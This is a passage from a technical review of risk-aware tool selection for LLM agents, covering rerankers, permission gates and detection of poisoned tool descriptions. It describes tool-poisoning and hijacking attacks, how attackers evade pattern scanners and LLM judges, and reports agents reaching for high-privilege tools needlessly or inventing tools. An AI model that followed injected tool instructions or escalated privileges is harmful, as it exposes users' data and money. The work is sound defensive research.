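| Shared permission | Both fall into the same high-risk permission category | 0.03 for each shared category |
| Risky co-occurrence | Both are at level 3 or above and appear together in training tasks | 0.15 |

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the list of all the tools' scores, $\hat A$ the normalised table of link weights and $\alpha$ the strength of the smoothing. The method takes one step along the links and averages the result with the original scores, which simplifies to

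$$\mathbf{s}' = \left(1 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)\mathbf{s} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\hat A\,\mathbf{s}.$$

For UltraTool, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so a tool keeps 90% of its own score and the rest depends on its neighbours. For Seal-Tools, $\alpha$ is 0.02, so the smoothing has little effect.

The graph helps when a task needs several tools that usually work together, because a strong match for one raises the scores of the others. But it doesn't make the list safer. If paying a balance and raising a credit limit often appear in the same tasks, a high score for the payment tool also lifts the credit tool. Two of the four link types also deliberately connect risky tools. Li and colleagues found in their tests that the graph improved relevance and slightly raised exposure. They treat it as a ranking aid and rely on the risk penalty and the rule filter for safety.

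### The rule filter and its soft caps

The penalty is a matter of degree, so a relevant enough tool can outweigh it. The optional rule filter adds limits. It needs a library whose owner has already checked every tool's risk level and permissions, since it uses the recorded labels instead of the risk head's predictions. It goes down the reranked list and accepts a tool only if the accepted list would still meet three conditions:

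- At most one tool is at risk level 3 or above.
- At most two tools fall into two or more of five high-risk permission categories: running shell commands, writing files, accessing the network, handling credentials and running code.
- No tool's description has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that of a tool already accepted.

The first rule accounts for most of the filtering in the bank example. Assuming that the other two rules don't apply, the filter goes through the original ranking at $\lambda = 0$, accepts pay_balance and balance_lookup, skips raise_credit_limit and accepts list_transactions. It keeps the payment tool only because that tool came first. The permission rule would probably not help, because it uses keywords such as "bash", "delete" and "password" to detect five categories, and moving money isn't one of them.

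The similarity rule keeps whichever near-duplicate ranks highest. If an attacker's copy of a Gmail tool outranks the original, the filter discards the original.

These caps are soft because the filter always returns a full list. If it runs out of acceptable tools, it fills the remaining places with the ones it skipped, in their original order. For example, if the bank's selector received five tools instead of three, the filter would accept pay_balance, balance_lookup, list_transactions and rewards_info, and have only risky tools left for the last place. It would then add raise_credit_limit, exceeding its limit of one risky tool.

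This never happened in Li and colleagues' tests, where the libraries had thousands of tools and plenty of alternatives. It is more likely in a small library, or in a specialised one where most tools are risky. Operators who want a firm limit can skip the refill step and return a shorter list, if the agent can handle one.

### When the user does want to pay

Suppose the customer says, "Pay the balance on my card," and the relevance scores stay the same. At $\lambda = 0.3$, pay_balance still ranks fourth, with a score of 0.625, so the selector doesn't receive it. The agent can look up the balance, list recent purchases and report reward points, but it can't make the payment.

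In practice the relevance scores would change, since the relevance head takes the task into account. With the other scores unchanged, pay_balance would need a relevance above 0.89 to get back into the top three. A good relevance head might score it that high, but the risk head can't raise its rank, because $f_{\text{risk}}(t)$ is the same whether the customer wants to pay or only asks what they owe.

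The problem also appears at the milder setting of 0.1. For UltraTool tasks that needed a risky tool, the top five included at least one suitable risky tool 66.0% of the time without the penalty, but only 50.6% with it.

### Risk that depends on the request

The obvious fix is to replace $f_{\text{risk}}(t)$ with a score $f_{\text{risk}}(q,t)$ that also depends on the request. A payment is equally hard to undo whether or not the user asked for it, so the new score would have to measure the harm a tool could do beyond what the request calls for. If this risk score were 0.25 for pay_balance when the customer asks to pay, the tool's overall score would be 0.775 at $\lambda = 0.3$ and it would rank first, while raise_credit_limit and close_card_account would still be excluded.

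Li and colleagues point out that learning such a score requires labels for task-tool pairs, but their labels are for tools alone. UltraTool has 2,032 tools and 1,000 test tasks, so there would be about two million pairs to label instead of 2,032 tools. Labelling only the 100 most relevant tools for each task would still take 100,000 judgements, or 300,000 if three annotators judged each pair.

*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what labels of this kind look like. It collects 890 pairs of agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts) that do similar jobs but differ in one important detail. In one pair, both skills draw a map and calculate distances, but only one returns the distances, so which skill is wrong depends on whether the user asked for them. For 424 of the pairs, the benchmark has two requests, each with a different skill as the right answer.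 These requests are a useful test because a score that ignores the request must be wrong for one of them.

Ding and colleagues tied every label to a specific passage in the skill and to supporting evidence, then had two language models judge a sample of 96 pairs. Both models matched the recorded labels on 88 pairs. The researchers found two mistakes among the other eight, and three more when they searched for similar cases. "Risk" in this benchmark means a conflict with the request, not danger, so the labels couldn't be used to train a safety score, but they show how much work creating one would involve.

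The benchmark also suggests that ranking by relevance alone doesn't reliably keep out conflicting skills. Four public skill retrievers put the right skill in the top three for 90% to 94% of requests, but they also put the conflicting skill there for 34% to 39%. On requests taken from realistic source tasks, they ranked the conflicting skill first in 25% to 29% of cases. Some of these errors came from truncating long texts, which can remove the only passage where the two skills differ. When one reranking model could read 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it ranked the conflicting skill first on 23.6% of these requests, down from 31.9%.

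A fixed tool score doesn't become useless once a request-dependent one exists. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, combine both. Their static score reflects what a skill $S$ is able to do, based on its permissions, wording and source. A second score, for the user's request $U$ and the current context $C$, estimates whether this particular call is dangerous. It draws on five signals:

- whether the request sounds destructive
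- whether the arguments are sensitive
- how trustworthy the earlier tool outputs are
- how risk has built up over the session
- whether untrusted content is flowing into a dangerous action, such as sending a message

After rescaling both scores (marked by tildes), the system takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

$$R_{\text{fused}} = w_{\text{static}}\,\tilde R_{\text{static}}(S) + w_{\text{trigger}}\,\tilde R_{\text{trigger}}(U,S,C)$$

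Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,000 recorded calls. On a type of attack absent from the training data, the combined score reached 0.439 on a measure of how well it ranks dangerous calls first, compared with 0.405 for the request-dependent score alone and 0.380 for the best static method. These gains are modest, and they were even smaller on familiar kinds of attack. A random ranking scores roughly the share of dangerous calls in the data, which here could be as high as 0.36.

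The training targets are a weak point too. Nobody had rated the calls on a continuous scale, so the team calculated 65% of each target from a label of allow, escalate or block and the other 35% from hand-written rules. The method also scores a finished call, including its arguments. A reranker acting on the candidate list would not have those arguments, though it could still use the request, the session's history and the trustworthiness of earlier outputs.

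Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, propose a simpler sum. A language model scores every tool in advance for the sensitivity of its inputs, the type of operation and the reach of its effects. At run time it scores the user's instruction, and then each planned call for sensitive values and for how well the tool fits the instruction. For a plan $p$,

$$S = U + \max_{a \in p}\,(T_a + C_a),$$

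where $U$ is the instruction's risk, $T_a$ the stored risk of tool $a$ and $C_a$ the risk of using it for this instruction. If $S$ exceeds a threshold, the agent has to ask for confirmation. Taking the maximum means that several harmless calls can't dilute a dangerous one.

With GPT-4o, the system flagged 83.0% of risky instructions that involved several apps. The rate fell to 76.6% without the joint score $C_a$ and to 72.4% without the tool score $T_a$. The joint score was also the largest source of errors, accounting for 47% of those analysed. However, all 1,200 test instructions were risky, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

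A legitimate payment can still exceed the threshold under this scheme, because a tool that fits the request well still carries its own risk. The customer then gets a confirmation prompt, whereas Li and colleagues' penalty would remove the tool without notice.

### Penalties, permissions and gates

Many retrievers don't consider risk. *SkillSeek* (2026), a retriever for large skill marketplaces, ranks skills by relevance without auditing them, so malicious skills are ranked the same way as safe ones. The paper suggests adding a risk scorer that drops dangerous skills before they reach the agent. *From Language to Action* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends MCP servers by relevance and technical compatibility, such as a matching programming language. The compatibility check prevents calls that would fail, but it doesn't exclude dangerous servers that are compatible.

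Systems that control access often use a yes-or-no test instead of a penalty. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a gateway that hides every tool the agent has no permission to use and checks permission again when a call arrives. In the study's 200 tasks, a forbidden tool was the best match for the request. Without guidance, three models picked the forbidden tool in 48% to 68.5% of cases, and the rate still reached 37.0% when they were given an explicit list of allowed tools. With the gateway, the rate is zero by design. High relevance can outweigh a penalty but can't override a missing permission. However, someone has to decide in advance what each agent may do. A bank agent that handles both questions and payments would need permission for both, so the gateway wouldn't change its list of candidate tools for "What do I owe?"

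*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps agents find other agents to work with. The system excludes any agent below a minimum level of trust, however relevant its skills, and then ranks the rest.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, come closest to solving the payment problem. Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, also has a penalty called $\lambda$, but applies it to a whole plan instead of a single tool. Every tool comes with a contract, a formal statement of what it needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The system looks for the sequence of tools $\pi$ that reaches the user's goal with the lowest score:

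$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t_i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{t_i \in \pi} \text{risk}(\rho_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of a step, normally 1, and the risk value of level $\rho_i$ is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The agent receives only the next tool in the plan. If that tool is risky and the user hasn't authorised it, the system hides it and instead offers a tool that can obtain the authorisation.

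When the bank's customer asks what they owe, the plan includes no payment tool, so the agent never receives one. If the customer asks to pay, the agent first receives a confirmation tool and gets pay_balance only after the customer confirms.

Here a low $\lambda$ causes the failures, whereas in Li and colleagues' reranker a high value can hide a tool the user needs. If the penalty is too small, the planner chooses a dangerous one-step shortcut over a longer route that includes confirmation, and the task fails when the gate blocks the shortcut. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half the tasks that needed authorisation failed in this way, and at $\lambda = 2$ none did.

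Iyer and Babu tested the system with a simulated agent that obeyed every malicious instruction it could. Attackers got it to call a dangerous tool in 25% of trials when the planner ignored risk, and in none with the full system. Seven real language models gave the same figures. But Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and the 25% is the share of tasks in which they included a dangerous shortcut. When an attacker could forge the authorisation, the rate with the full system rose to 25%.

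The larger obstacle is writing the contracts. Iyer and Babu annotated 100 tools, with two people assigning the risk levels, and used the higher level whenever the two disagreed. Li and colleagues' median rule, by contrast, can produce the lower one. Annotating an open registry this way would be a huge task, and more than half the tools in Afsar's sample of the MCP Registry lacked even the basic annotations.

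Contracts can also be false. In a follow-up, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) let an attacker edit them. Relabelling a dangerous tool as low-risk had no effect by itself, because the tool still wasn't part of the plan. But when the attacker also changed the contract to say that the tool could reach the user's goal in one step, the planner chose it every time, and no value of $\lambda$ prevented this. They propose having a trusted party sign the contracts, comparing the contracts with a verified copy, and checking each tool's actual effects when it runs.

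Li and colleagues' reranker has no planning step that an attacker must get past. A hostile publisher improves both the relevance and risk terms of a tool's score by writing a description that matches the task and sounds harmless.

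## What lower exposure costs in relevance

Li and colleagues tested their reranker on ordinary benchmark tools with no attacker present, so the results concern operational risk. With the rule filter on, the share of risky tools in the top five fell by more than half. For tasks that need a risky tool, however, the chance that the list contained one fell from 66.0% to 39.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missing tool is compared with a misused one.

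### Measuring relevance and exposure

NDCG@k measures relevance. In the simplest version, a tool $t$ has a gain $g(t)$ of 1 if it suits the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the gain shrinks with each step down the list. Dividing by the total for the best possible order puts the score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(t_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

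A suitable tool counts fully in first place, 63% in second and 39% in fifth.

The risky-tool violation rate measures exposure. Let $Q$ be the set of test tasks, $\sigma_q$ the top $k$ tools for task $q$, and $r_t$ the risk level of tool $t$:

$$\text{RVR@}k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{|\{t \in \sigma_q : r_t \ge 3\}|}{k}$$

SRR@k uses the same formula with a threshold of 4. In a list of five, each risky tool adds 0.2, so an RVR@5 of 0.145 means about 0.7 risky tools per list. RVR@k ignores a tool's position and treats levels 3 and 5 alike. Iyer and Babu also report a severity-weighted exposure total that uses the same risk values as their planner. With every tool visible, their agent had 26 risky tools and a weighted total of 95.

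RVR@k also ignores whether the task needed the risky tool. Safety-adjusted NDCG, or sNDCG, doesn't solve this. It sets the gain of every tool at level 4 or 5 to zero:

$$\tilde g(t) = g(t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_t < 4]$$

An unsuitable tool already has zero gain, so the adjustment affects only the severe tools that a task needs. In some results, sNDCG is higher than NDCG, which can happen only if the ideal ranking also leaves out severe tools. In that case, sNDCG doesn't fall when a file-deletion tool is dropped, even if the user wants to delete a file.

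Two further measures divide the tasks by the levels of their suitable tools. Let $R_q$ be the set of tools that suit task $q$. The set $Q_{\text{safe}}$ contains the tasks for which every tool in $R_q$ is below level 3, and $Q_{\text{need}}$ contains the rest.

$$\text{Safe-RVR@}k = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{\text{safe}}} \frac{|\{t \in \sigma_q : r_t \ge 3\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{NeedRisk-Hit@}k = \frac{|\{q \in Q_{\text{need}} : \text{some } t \in \sigma_q \cap R_q \text{ has } r_t \ge 3\}|}{|Q_{\text{need}}|}$$

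Safe-RVR counts only needless exposure, but it doesn't count needless risky tools that appear when a task needs a different risky tool. NeedRisk-Hit is the share of tasks in $Q_{\text{need}}$ whose list includes at least one needed risky tool, even if the task needs several.

The bank example shows why one measure is not enough. The selector receives three tools whose relevance scores are the same for both requests, and each request has one suitable tool.

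| Request | λ | NDCG@3 | RVR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do I owe on my card?" | 0 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Pay the balance on my card" | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

RVR@3 is identical for the two requests, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ it is perfect for both, although the second customer can't pay.

### Results on UltraTool and Seal-Tools

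The main comparison uses 1,000 tasks from UltraTool and 700 from Seal-Tools. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) introduced UltraTool, which starts from real user requests. For *Seal-Tools* (2024), Wu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate both the tools and the tasks.

| System | UltraTool NDCG@5 | UltraTool RVR@5 | UltraTool SRR@5 | Seal-Tools NDCG@5 | Seal-Tools RVR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
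| Plain retriever | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.078 | 0.787 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-0.5B as reranker | 0.275 | 0.119 | 0.042 | 0.554 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2-1.5B as reranker | 0.505 | 0.178 | 0.082 | 0.646 | 0.026 |
| Risk-aware reranker, λ = 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.145 | 0.062 | 0.831 | 0.011 |
| The same with the rule filter | 0.522 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.828 | 0.007 |

On UltraTool, the unfiltered risk-aware reranker exposes more risk than Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with much worse relevance. It also exposes more risk than five tools drawn at random, which would have an expected RVR@5 of 0.135 because 275 of UltraTool's 2,032 tools are risky. A system can therefore get a low RVR@5 just by ranking badly, so the metric means little without a relevance score.

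The relevance gains are large, but the system was compared with weak rerankers. Li and colleagues tested it against eight general-purpose rerankers, seven of which ranked UltraTool's tools worse than the plain retriever did. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, the paper behind the ToolRet-BGE encoder. When they used a general-purpose model called MonoT5 to rerank another retriever's results, average NDCG@10 fell from 33.8 to 28.9 on a scale of 100. The risk-aware system had the advantage of being trained on tasks from the benchmark. It also scored the whole library, while the other rerankers received only the retriever's top 100 tools. This lowered its result, which rose to 0.621 when it was restricted to the same 100 tools.

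Chance could explain part of the unfiltered reranker's safety gain. Its RVR@5 is 0.031 lower than the plain retriever's, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.028. The rule filter's effect is much clearer, since its RVR@5 is 0.103 lower than the plain retriever's, with a standard deviation of 0.011.

Seal-Tools is an easier case because fewer than 2% of its tools are risky. Even the plain retriever included a risky tool in only about one in ten lists. The filter barely reduced relevance because it rarely had anything to remove.

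### What each component adds

The components pull in different directions, as the UltraTool results show when they are added one at a time.

| Setting | NDCG@5 | RVR@5 | Safe-RVR@5 | NeedRisk-Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance head only | 0.558 | 0.188 | 0.026 | 0.660 |
| + risk head | 0.551 | 0.138 | 0.015 | 0.506 |
| + graph | 0.562 | 0.145 | 0.015 | 0.489 |
| + rule filter | 0.522 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.397 |

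Training for relevance alone raised NDCG@5 from the plain retriever's 0.429 to 0.558, but also RVR@5 from 0.176 to 0.188 and SRR@5 from 0.078 to 0.097. Li and colleagues attribute the increases in RVR@5 and SRR@5 to risky tools that are plausible matches for a task. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since a better ranker also finds more of the risky tools that tasks need.

The risk head then reduced RVR@5 to 0.138 with very little loss of relevance. The graph restored some relevance, but it left needless exposure unchanged and slightly reduced the chance of finding a risky tool when one was needed.

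Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ has diminishing returns. With the graph in use, raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowered RVR@5 from 0.190 to 0.145 and NDCG@5 from 0.569 to 0.562. Raising it again to 0.2 lowered RVR@5 to 0.111 and NDCG@5 to 0.544. Per unit of exposure removed, the second increase reduced relevance over three times as much as the first.

The rule filter does better than a high penalty on these two measures. Without the graph, $\lambda = 0.2$ gave an NDCG@5 of 0.526 and an RVR@5 of 0.100. The full system at $\lambda = 0.1$ had nearly the same NDCG@5, 0.522, and a lower RVR@5, 0.073.

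The filter lowers exposure even without the trained reranker. On UltraTool, applying it directly to the plain retriever's list gave an RVR@5 of 0.066, slightly below the full system's 0.073, and reduced NDCG@5 only from 0.429 to 0.410. Once the filter is on, the trained heads and the graph mainly improve relevance. An operator with a labelled library but no training data could install the filter alone and get most of the reduction in exposure.

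### Tasks that need a risky tool

Together, the risk head and the filter lost about 40% of the NeedRisk hits that the relevance head achieved alone. More than half of that loss came from the risk head, before the filter was applied. On Seal-Tools, the hit rate fell from 0.727 to 0.545, but those values would fit three training runs on as few as 11 tasks, so they are weak evidence.

A little over a third of UltraTool's tasks must need a risky tool, because RVR@5 with the relevance head alone was 0.472 on those tasks, 0.026 on the others and 0.188 overall. By the same arithmetic, roughly nine-tenths of the fall in RVR@5 from 0.188 to 0.073 came from tasks that needed a risky tool. Needless exposure on the other tasks was low to begin with, at about one risky tool in every eight lists.

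Many of the tools the filter removed were surplus. On tasks that needed a risky tool, the average number of risky tools in the list fell from 2.4 to 0.9. However, the filter often kept the wrong one. It allows at most one risky tool per list, so an average of 0.9 means that nearly nine lists in ten contained one, but only four in ten contained one the task needed. In almost half of these tasks, the agent was exposed to a risky tool it didn't need and lacked the one it did. The filter keeps the highest-ranked risky tool, so whether it keeps the right one depends on the ranking.

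### How far the evidence goes

The filter uses the same risk labels as RVR@5, and its limit of one risky tool caps RVR@5 at 0.2 for any ranking. The low figure therefore confirms that the filter works as designed, but it doesn't show that the lists would be safer when judged independently. The stricter human auditor would probably have counted some of the remaining tools as risky. Scoring the finished lists with independent human labels would be a much stronger test.

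Li and colleagues also built a stress test for the case the system is meant to handle, where the right tool is safe or appropriate but the retriever also returns similar, risky ones. With the filter, RVR@5 fell from 0.393 to 0.111. NDCG@5 also fell, from 0.658 to 0.478, and over half of that loss came before the filter. On the main benchmark, by contrast, the reranker had improved relevance. The stress test has only 30 tasks, too few to show which result is more typical.

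They then inspected the filtered lists for six tasks by hand. The tasks needed 16 tools in total, but the lists contained only eight of them, and no list was complete. These counts are less encouraging than their conclusion that the filter keeps task-critical tools. For a credit-card repayment, the list had the tools for logging in and looking up the debt but lacked the third tool, presumably the one that makes the payment.

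The study did not run any tools or give the lists to an agent, so it did not measure task completion or harm. A direct test of the reranker would need to record risky-tool exposure and task success in the same runs, as *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) does.

### What a missing or misused tool leads to

Other studies give some idea of how the tool list affects task success. When Shi and colleagues replaced hand-picked tools with retrieved ones on part of ToolBench, the success rate of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, fell by 11.4 points to 50.6%. *The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (2026) tested lists of 32 tools on 304 tasks. Reordering the same tools raised success from 73.7% to 77.3%, and also choosing better tools raised it to 89.8%. Coverage improved most on long tasks, where one missing tool can block the later steps.

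An agent that lacks the right tool sometimes misuses another or invents one instead of stopping. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gave models a request along with one irrelevant tool. Qwen3-32B misused that tool or invented another in 46.6% of cases, and in 50.7% with its reasoning mode on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one where it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, across eight reasons for holding back that included missing tools. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't rebook it. Hiding a payment tool may therefore do more harm than leaving a bill unpaid if the agent has already carried out the earlier steps.

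The benefit of hiding a tool depends on how likely the agent is to misuse it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Over five turns, in which the low-privilege tools returned temporary errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each used a high-privilege tool before exhausting the low-privilege ones in under 10% of cases. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 of 544 scenarios, but turned to one in 35 more after trying two low-privilege tools. Using a high-privilege tool unnecessarily isn't always harmful, so these rates are higher than the rate of actual harm.

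### Choosing an operating point

An operator can compare settings by estimating what each would cost. Suppose $n_{\text{need}}$ tasks need a risky tool and $n_{\text{safe}}$ don't. Let $h$ be NeedRisk-Hit@5, $v$ be Safe-RVR@5 and $m$ the chance that the agent misuses a risky tool it was shown needlessly. With costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ for a missing tool and $C_{\text{misuse}}$ for a misused one, the expected cost is

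$$n_{\text{need}}(1-h)\,C_{\text{miss}} + 5\,n_{\text{safe}}\,v\,m\,C_{\text{misuse}}.$$

The example below uses the UltraTool results for $h$ and $v$, and every other input is invented. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 need a risky tool. The agent misuses one in 100 of the risky tools it is needlessly shown, and a missing tool costs $5.

| Setting | Tasks missing the risky tool | Expected misuses | Total if a misuse costs $100 | $200 | $500 |
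|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance head only | 34.0 | 1.17 | **$287** | $404 | $755 |
| + risk head | 49.4 | 0.66 | $313 | **$379** | $578 |
| + graph and rule filter | 60.3 | 0.46 | $347 | $393 | **$531** |

Each setting has the lowest loss in one column. With these invented inputs, the risk head is worth using once a misuse is about 30 times as bad as a missing tool, and the filter once it is about 54 times as bad. Both thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. If the agent misused one tool in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the thresholds would be ten times higher, so a more reliable model justifies a looser setting. If 36% of tasks needed a risky tool, as on UltraTool, the thresholds would be about five times higher.

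The formula doesn't count unneeded risky tools on tasks that need a different one, or safe tools that drop out of the list. It also applies the same penalty to every missing tool, although a missing tool does much less harm when the agent can search again or ask the user than when it guesses.

A bank could run the same reranker with different settings for different agents. An assistant that only answers questions about accounts almost never needs a risky tool, so the filter would barely reduce the relevance of its results. For an agent whose main job is making payments, the same filter would often hide the tool it needs.

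## Screening tool descriptions for manipulation

Text screening checks each tool description for signs that someone wrote it to manipulate the model, which re-ranking by risk does not do. It needs neither the tool's code nor the user's request, so an operator can screen each tool once, when it enters the library, and the verification layer can apply the stored result to every candidate list. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined twelve agent frameworks and found that none checks the content of tool descriptions, so developers have to add this step themselves.

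### What each check looks for

The simplest check is a pattern rule, which flags any description that contains a certain phrase or kind of text, such as an instruction to use another tool, a web address or a long encoded string. Pattern rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they miss the same instruction when it is worded differently.

A classifier trained on descriptions that people have labelled hostile or honest can flag wording that no rule covers. Meta's PromptGuard is a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in text that it processes.

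A known-answer test gives a language model a simple instruction, followed by the tool description. Shi and colleagues tried this test against ToolHijacker, instructing the model to repeat "Hello World!" and ignore the text that followed. If the model fails to do so, the description is presumed to contain something that diverted it.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

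$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Attack text that a computer has optimised token by token often reads like gibberish and scores much higher.

But the perplexity of a whole description can hide a few strange tokens in a longer text. Suppose 35 tokens in a description have a probability of one in ten and five have a probability of one in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole text is only about 24, but for the five tokens alone it is 10,000. Windowed perplexity therefore scores short stretches separately and flags the description if any stretch exceeds a threshold.

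An LLM judge is a language model that checks whether a tool description is malicious. It can take the description's meaning into account, but it needs a model call for each description, and the attacker's text becomes part of its input.

### Why honest descriptions raise alarms

Tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions to the model about when and how to use the tool, unlike most emails and web pages. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), an injection detector called PromptLocate flagged every benign tool description tested.

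Narrower rules have the same problem. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner wrongly flagged nine honest descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool from the same publisher, as in "Use read_text_file instead". This is useful advice for a model, but it has the same form as an attacker's order to use someone else's tool. A scanner could flag only references to tools on other servers, but the study didn't test this.

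LLM judges can also mistake powerful tools for malicious ones. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of security flaws in MCP servers, ran Cisco's scanner with an LLM judge on 130 servers that had no known flaws of the kind it was studying. The scanner flagged 32 of them (24.6%) because the judge read the descriptions, not the code, and labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe. Such a judge partly measures operational risk, which the reranker already handles.

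### Tests against persuasive descriptions

ToolHijacker's descriptions come in two versions. A language model writes the first in fluent sentences, and an algorithm also adjusts individual tokens in the second. Shi and colleagues planted seven descriptions of each version in each of their two libraries and tried three checks.

| Check | Fluent version caught (MetaTool, ToolBench) | Token-optimised version caught (MetaTool, ToolBench) | False alarms (MetaTool, ToolBench) |
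|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test | 0 of 7, 0 of 7 | 0 of 7, 0 of 7 | 0%, 0.01% |
| Perplexity | 0 of 7, 0 of 7 | 0 of 7, 1 of 7 | 1.01%, 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | 1 of 7, 0 of 7 | 3 of 7, 2 of 7 | 0%, 2.99% |

On MetaTool, windowed perplexity missed six of the seven fluent manipulative descriptions (85.71%), with a false-alarm rate under 1%. One more detection would have changed the miss rate by 14 points, so that percentage is imprecise. The false-alarm rates are more precise because the tool libraries are large. On ToolBench, the same check found two token-optimised descriptions and wrongly flagged about 290 legitimate tools.

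The known-answer test failed because it checks for text that diverts a model to a different task, and a description that recommends its own tool for the current task doesn't divert the model.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on one benchmark and 78.7% on another, while three scanners that combine keyword rules with other methods caught at most 8.5%. The descriptions contained phrases such as "always choose", which are conspicuous to a reader but didn't match the scanners' rules. The same scanners caught every description that an attacker had merely wrapped in a tag marked "important". The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates, so the judge may also have flagged more harmless descriptions than the scanners did.

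The judge's success also depended on the attacks being overt. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) created tools whose descriptions give no overtly malicious orders but present private information, such as the conversation so far, as something the tool needs to work properly. They ran four detectors on 200 of these tools and 200 benign ones: PromptGuard, a known-answer test, an LLM judge called PromptArmor and a scanner built for MCP. Each detector missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the benign ones. Dai and colleagues had adapted their judge from PromptArmor, so nearly the same method caught about four in five malicious descriptions in their tests but almost none in these.

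Dai and colleagues reported in October 2026 that when tool descriptions were optimised to look ordinary, five detectors caught them at most 4.25% of the time on one benchmark and 6.36% on another.

### Pattern rules on MCP tools

Explicit instructions should be easier to find. Shaikh and Montaruli built 45 attack scenarios, most of them designed to make an agent send a secret file to an attacker. They ran three checks on the scenarios' 95 tool descriptions and on 125 benign ones from ten public MCP servers. An agent could run the same checks when it registers a tool.

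| Check | Scenarios rejected | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded content | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The instruction check alone accounts for all 20 rejections. The other two checks only added false alarms, so dropping them would have cut the false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 4.8% without losing any detections. The encoding check looked for two common formats, but the attacks used a third format.

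The 44.4% is the share of scenarios the scanner rejected. A scenario can include several tools, and the scanner rejected it if any of their descriptions raised a flag, so the share of individual hostile descriptions it would catch could be quite different. In many of the 25 missed scenarios, the malicious instruction was phrased as a company policy or written in another language. In others, it was in the tool's output, which a description scanner doesn't check.

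A simpler rule also stopped some attacks without judging the wording of tool descriptions. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios where the hostile server copied a legitimate tool's name. An attacker could avoid this rule by choosing a new name.

Cisco's scanner, a free tool for checking MCP servers, did worse on real servers that researchers had tampered with. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it in offline mode, which uses ten sets of pattern rules and no LLM judge. It flagged 15.9% of 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, so a flag in this test was no evidence that an attack had taken effect.

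The 16.3% may overstate how many honest tools the scanner flagged. Some of the other sessions had tampered servers whose attack never took effect, and a flag there counted as a false alarm even if the description was hostile. The detection rate was low partly because the scanner's rules match exact phrases from published attacks, which King and colleagues had paraphrased. In addition, 52 of the 82 tampered versions changed only the server's behaviour and left its descriptions unchanged.

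No text check can find those 52, and neither can a hash check, because it only detects that a description has changed. The hostile Gmail tool that secretly forwards a copy of each message is similar, since its description can be ordinary. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) instead generates descriptions from the tool's code.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar sources

Trained classifiers have produced the best published detection result. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) collected 1,440 tool descriptions, and several of their models separated the malicious ones from the benign perfectly.

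However, the hostile descriptions came from a research benchmark called MCPTox, while the honest ones came from popular repositories and large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A classifier could therefore score 100% by learning how the two collections differ in style.

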